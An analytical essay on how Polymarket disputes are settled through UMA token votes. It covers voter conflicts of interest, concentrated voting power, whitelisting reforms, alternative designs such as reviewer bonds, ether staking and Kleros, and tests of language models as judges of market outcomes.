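Many UMA token holders, whom Polymarket calls impartial, also trade on its markets. Barron's (2026) looked at a random sample of 50 questions that UMA votes had settled over four months. In 36 of them, at least one voter had an active bet on the answer, and all of these voters voted the way they had bet. In a separate market about Trump and Xi, two voters held positions that would pay out on "No", and both voted "No". *Polymarket’s Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* (Chepkova, 2026) reports that The Wall Street Journal also found UMA voters with positions in the markets they were resolving.

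This looks bad, but it doesn't prove the bets caused the votes. Someone who reads the rules and concludes the answer is "No" may buy "No" shares and then honestly vote "No". A better test would look at people who changed their bets after the dispute began or voted against their own earlier reading of a similar rule.

The incentive to vote for one's own bet is strong. Suppose a voter will lose $100 of her stake if she ends up in the minority, and she owns shares that pay $50,000 if "Yes" wins. She thinks the correct answer is "No" and expects most people to vote that way. Voting "Yes" is still worthwhile if it has more than a one in 500 chance of changing the result. Few small token holders have such a chance, but a large one may.

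A voter like this is no longer playing a pure beauty contest, because she cares which answer wins. That could lead her to vote against a mistaken majority, but only if she would profit from a different answer.

A few voters also hold much of the voting power. The top ten voters held about 30% of the tokens in an average vote at the time of the suit dispute, according to The Defiant. Rahman and colleagues found that the top five wallets controlled 45.6% of votes and the top 13 controlled more than 65%. The top 13 could therefore pass any answer by themselves, and the top five could block one. One person can own several wallets, so control may be even more concentrated.

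Liu and colleagues compared the value of the staked tokens with the money traders had in each disputed market. In 24 of about 3,000 markets, someone could have gained more from a false result than the tokens needed to control the vote were worth. That is under 1%, but an attacker would choose those markets. UMA's main protection is that its token should lose value if people stop trusting it, but a holder who stands to win more on Polymarket than her tokens are worth can accept that loss.

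### What the operators changed

In August 2025, UMA began allowing only 37 approved addresses to propose answers on Polymarket, according to Catenaa's *UMA to Limit Polymarket Resolution Proposals to Whitelisted Users to Reduce Disputes* (2025). Anyone could still challenge a proposed answer. The Block's *UMA’s oracle update to limit Polymarket resolution proposals to whitelisted parties* explains that inexperienced proposers had often proposed answers too early, lost their bonds and delayed markets by up to four days.

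Disputes were rarer under the new system. In Nechepurenko's data, people disputed 0.26% of 55,132 proposals on the contract that uses it, compared with 0.7% to 2.6% on the four older contracts. The reform may not explain the whole difference, because the types of question also differed and Nechepurenko could not establish whether the new contract enforced the list for every proposal.

The change also concentrated the first step, proposing answers, among a few addresses. In November 2025 one address made 45% of the proposals on the new contract, and five made 71%. First proposals matched the final answer 99.9% of the time that month, but this is weak evidence of their accuracy, because an unchallenged proposal automatically becomes the final answer.

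Polymarket no longer uses a vote to settle bets on whether a cryptocurrency will rise or fall over a fixed period. A program compares the average prices at the start and end of the period, using data from Chainlink, a service that supplies prices to blockchains. No one has to guess how others will vote, though traders may still try to move the price.

Other disputes still went to token holders in late 2026. OpenZeppelin's audit in July covered a new UMA contract for the second version of Polymarket's system. The new contract keeps the token vote, but UMA's team opens each request and chooses its bond. Only an authorised resolver can record the final answer. A Polymarket administrator or arbitrator can also settle a market by a separate route. OpenZeppelin assumed that everyone in these roles was honest, so the audit did not assess the damage they could do.

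EconoTimes' *Polymarket Puts Bitcoin (BTC) Contract on Satoshi Wallets Into Final Review* describes a Polymarket question about activity in wallets that a data company attributes to Bitcoin's unknown creator. Traders had challenged two proposals to settle it as "Yes", and it was still unsettled on 6 December.

Polymarket's founder, Shayne Coplan, called the dispute process "messy" in March 2026 and promised fixes. The Paypers reported that a new token might replace the UMA vote. But if the new token's holders can also bet, and earn rewards for siding with the majority, they will have the same incentives as UMA's voters.

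### Reviewers, ether and surprising answers

Liu and colleagues would keep the token vote but let anyone who thinks the result is wrong post a bond and request a second, trusted review. If the reviewers also found the result wrong, the voters who backed it would lose their stakes to the traders they harmed. Voters would have to consider what the reviewers will find, as well as how other voters will vote.

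The system would also work out how much stake each dispute needs and pay enough voters to study it. Liu and colleagues simulated this with past Polymarket disputes. If checking an answer cost a voter $1 on average, a total reward of about $120 was enough for 99% of the markets with sufficient stake behind them. If it cost $4, the reward needed was $480, which is still less than one forfeited bond.

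The plan assumes that each question has a right answer. It would work for the mineral deal, where a reviewer could have checked whether Ukraine had agreed to anything. In the dispute over the suit, reviewers would have had to confiscate the stakes of people who read an ordinary word differently. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this and do not address ambiguous questions.

Another proposal is to have voters stake ether. Ether is worth far more in total than UMA, so controlling the vote would be more expensive. Catenaa reports that Polymarket and UMA were exploring a new oracle with EigenLayer, a project that lets people use ether already staked on Ethereum to back other services. But ether would hardly lose value if one oracle gave a false answer, so the threat of a falling token price would no longer deter voters from lying. Someone would also have to decide which voters had lied before taking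 their ether as a penalty.

One idea for Kleros is to use the surprisingly popular rule, which picks the answer that gets more votes than people predicted. The rule could let a well-informed minority win, but a jury of three is far too small for it. Suppose two honest jurors vote for the contractor and predict that 10% of votes will go to the customer. The third juror, bribed by the customer, votes for the customer and predicts 0%. The customer gets 33% of the votes, well above the average prediction of about 7%, and so wins. A larger panel would make this manipulation harder but not impossible.

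### AI judges

Language models could also replace some of the voters. Wen and colleagues gave five models 259 disputed Polymarket questions and asked them to answer using only information from before UMA's decision. DeepSeek V3.1 matched the final result in 89.6% of cases, Qwen Max in 89.2% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 88.0%, while two versions of GPT-4o matched it in 78.4% and 71.4%.

These figures measure agreement with UMA, not accuracy. DeepSeek disagreed with the official result in 27 cases, and the test does not show whether the model or UMA was right. Training a model to score well on this test would reward it for predicting how token holders vote, even when they are wrong. Some of the questions may also have been fairly easy, because the sample included markets that settled on a second proposal without a decisive vote.

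Tests on ordinary questions give similar results. Rahman and colleagues cite a 2025 Chainlink study in which language models correctly answered 89.3% of 1,660 Polymarket questions, including 99.7% of those on sport and 84.3% of those on politics.

Kota tested panels of language models on 1,189 questions from Kalshi, an American exchange whose staff decide the answers. Three models, GPT-5 Nano, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3, read the same search results. The best single model was right 82.4% of the time. When the models answered separately and Kota weighted their votes by confidence, the panel was right 83.4% of the time. The gain was small because the models tended to make the same mistakes.

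When the models could read one another's answers and revise their own, accuracy fell to about 76%, below that of any single model. Kota found that confident wrong answers had led other models to abandon correct ones. The models were not rewarded for agreeing, so a panel can lose information even without that incentive if its members see each other's answers before finalizing their own.

Kota suggests having people decide only the questions on which the models disagree or are not highly confident. The models were unanimous and highly confident on 47% of the questions and right on 97.9% of those, which leaves about 12 mistakes in some 560 answers. Stronger models have come out since and may need less help on questions of fact, but they would still need a rule for what counts as a suit.
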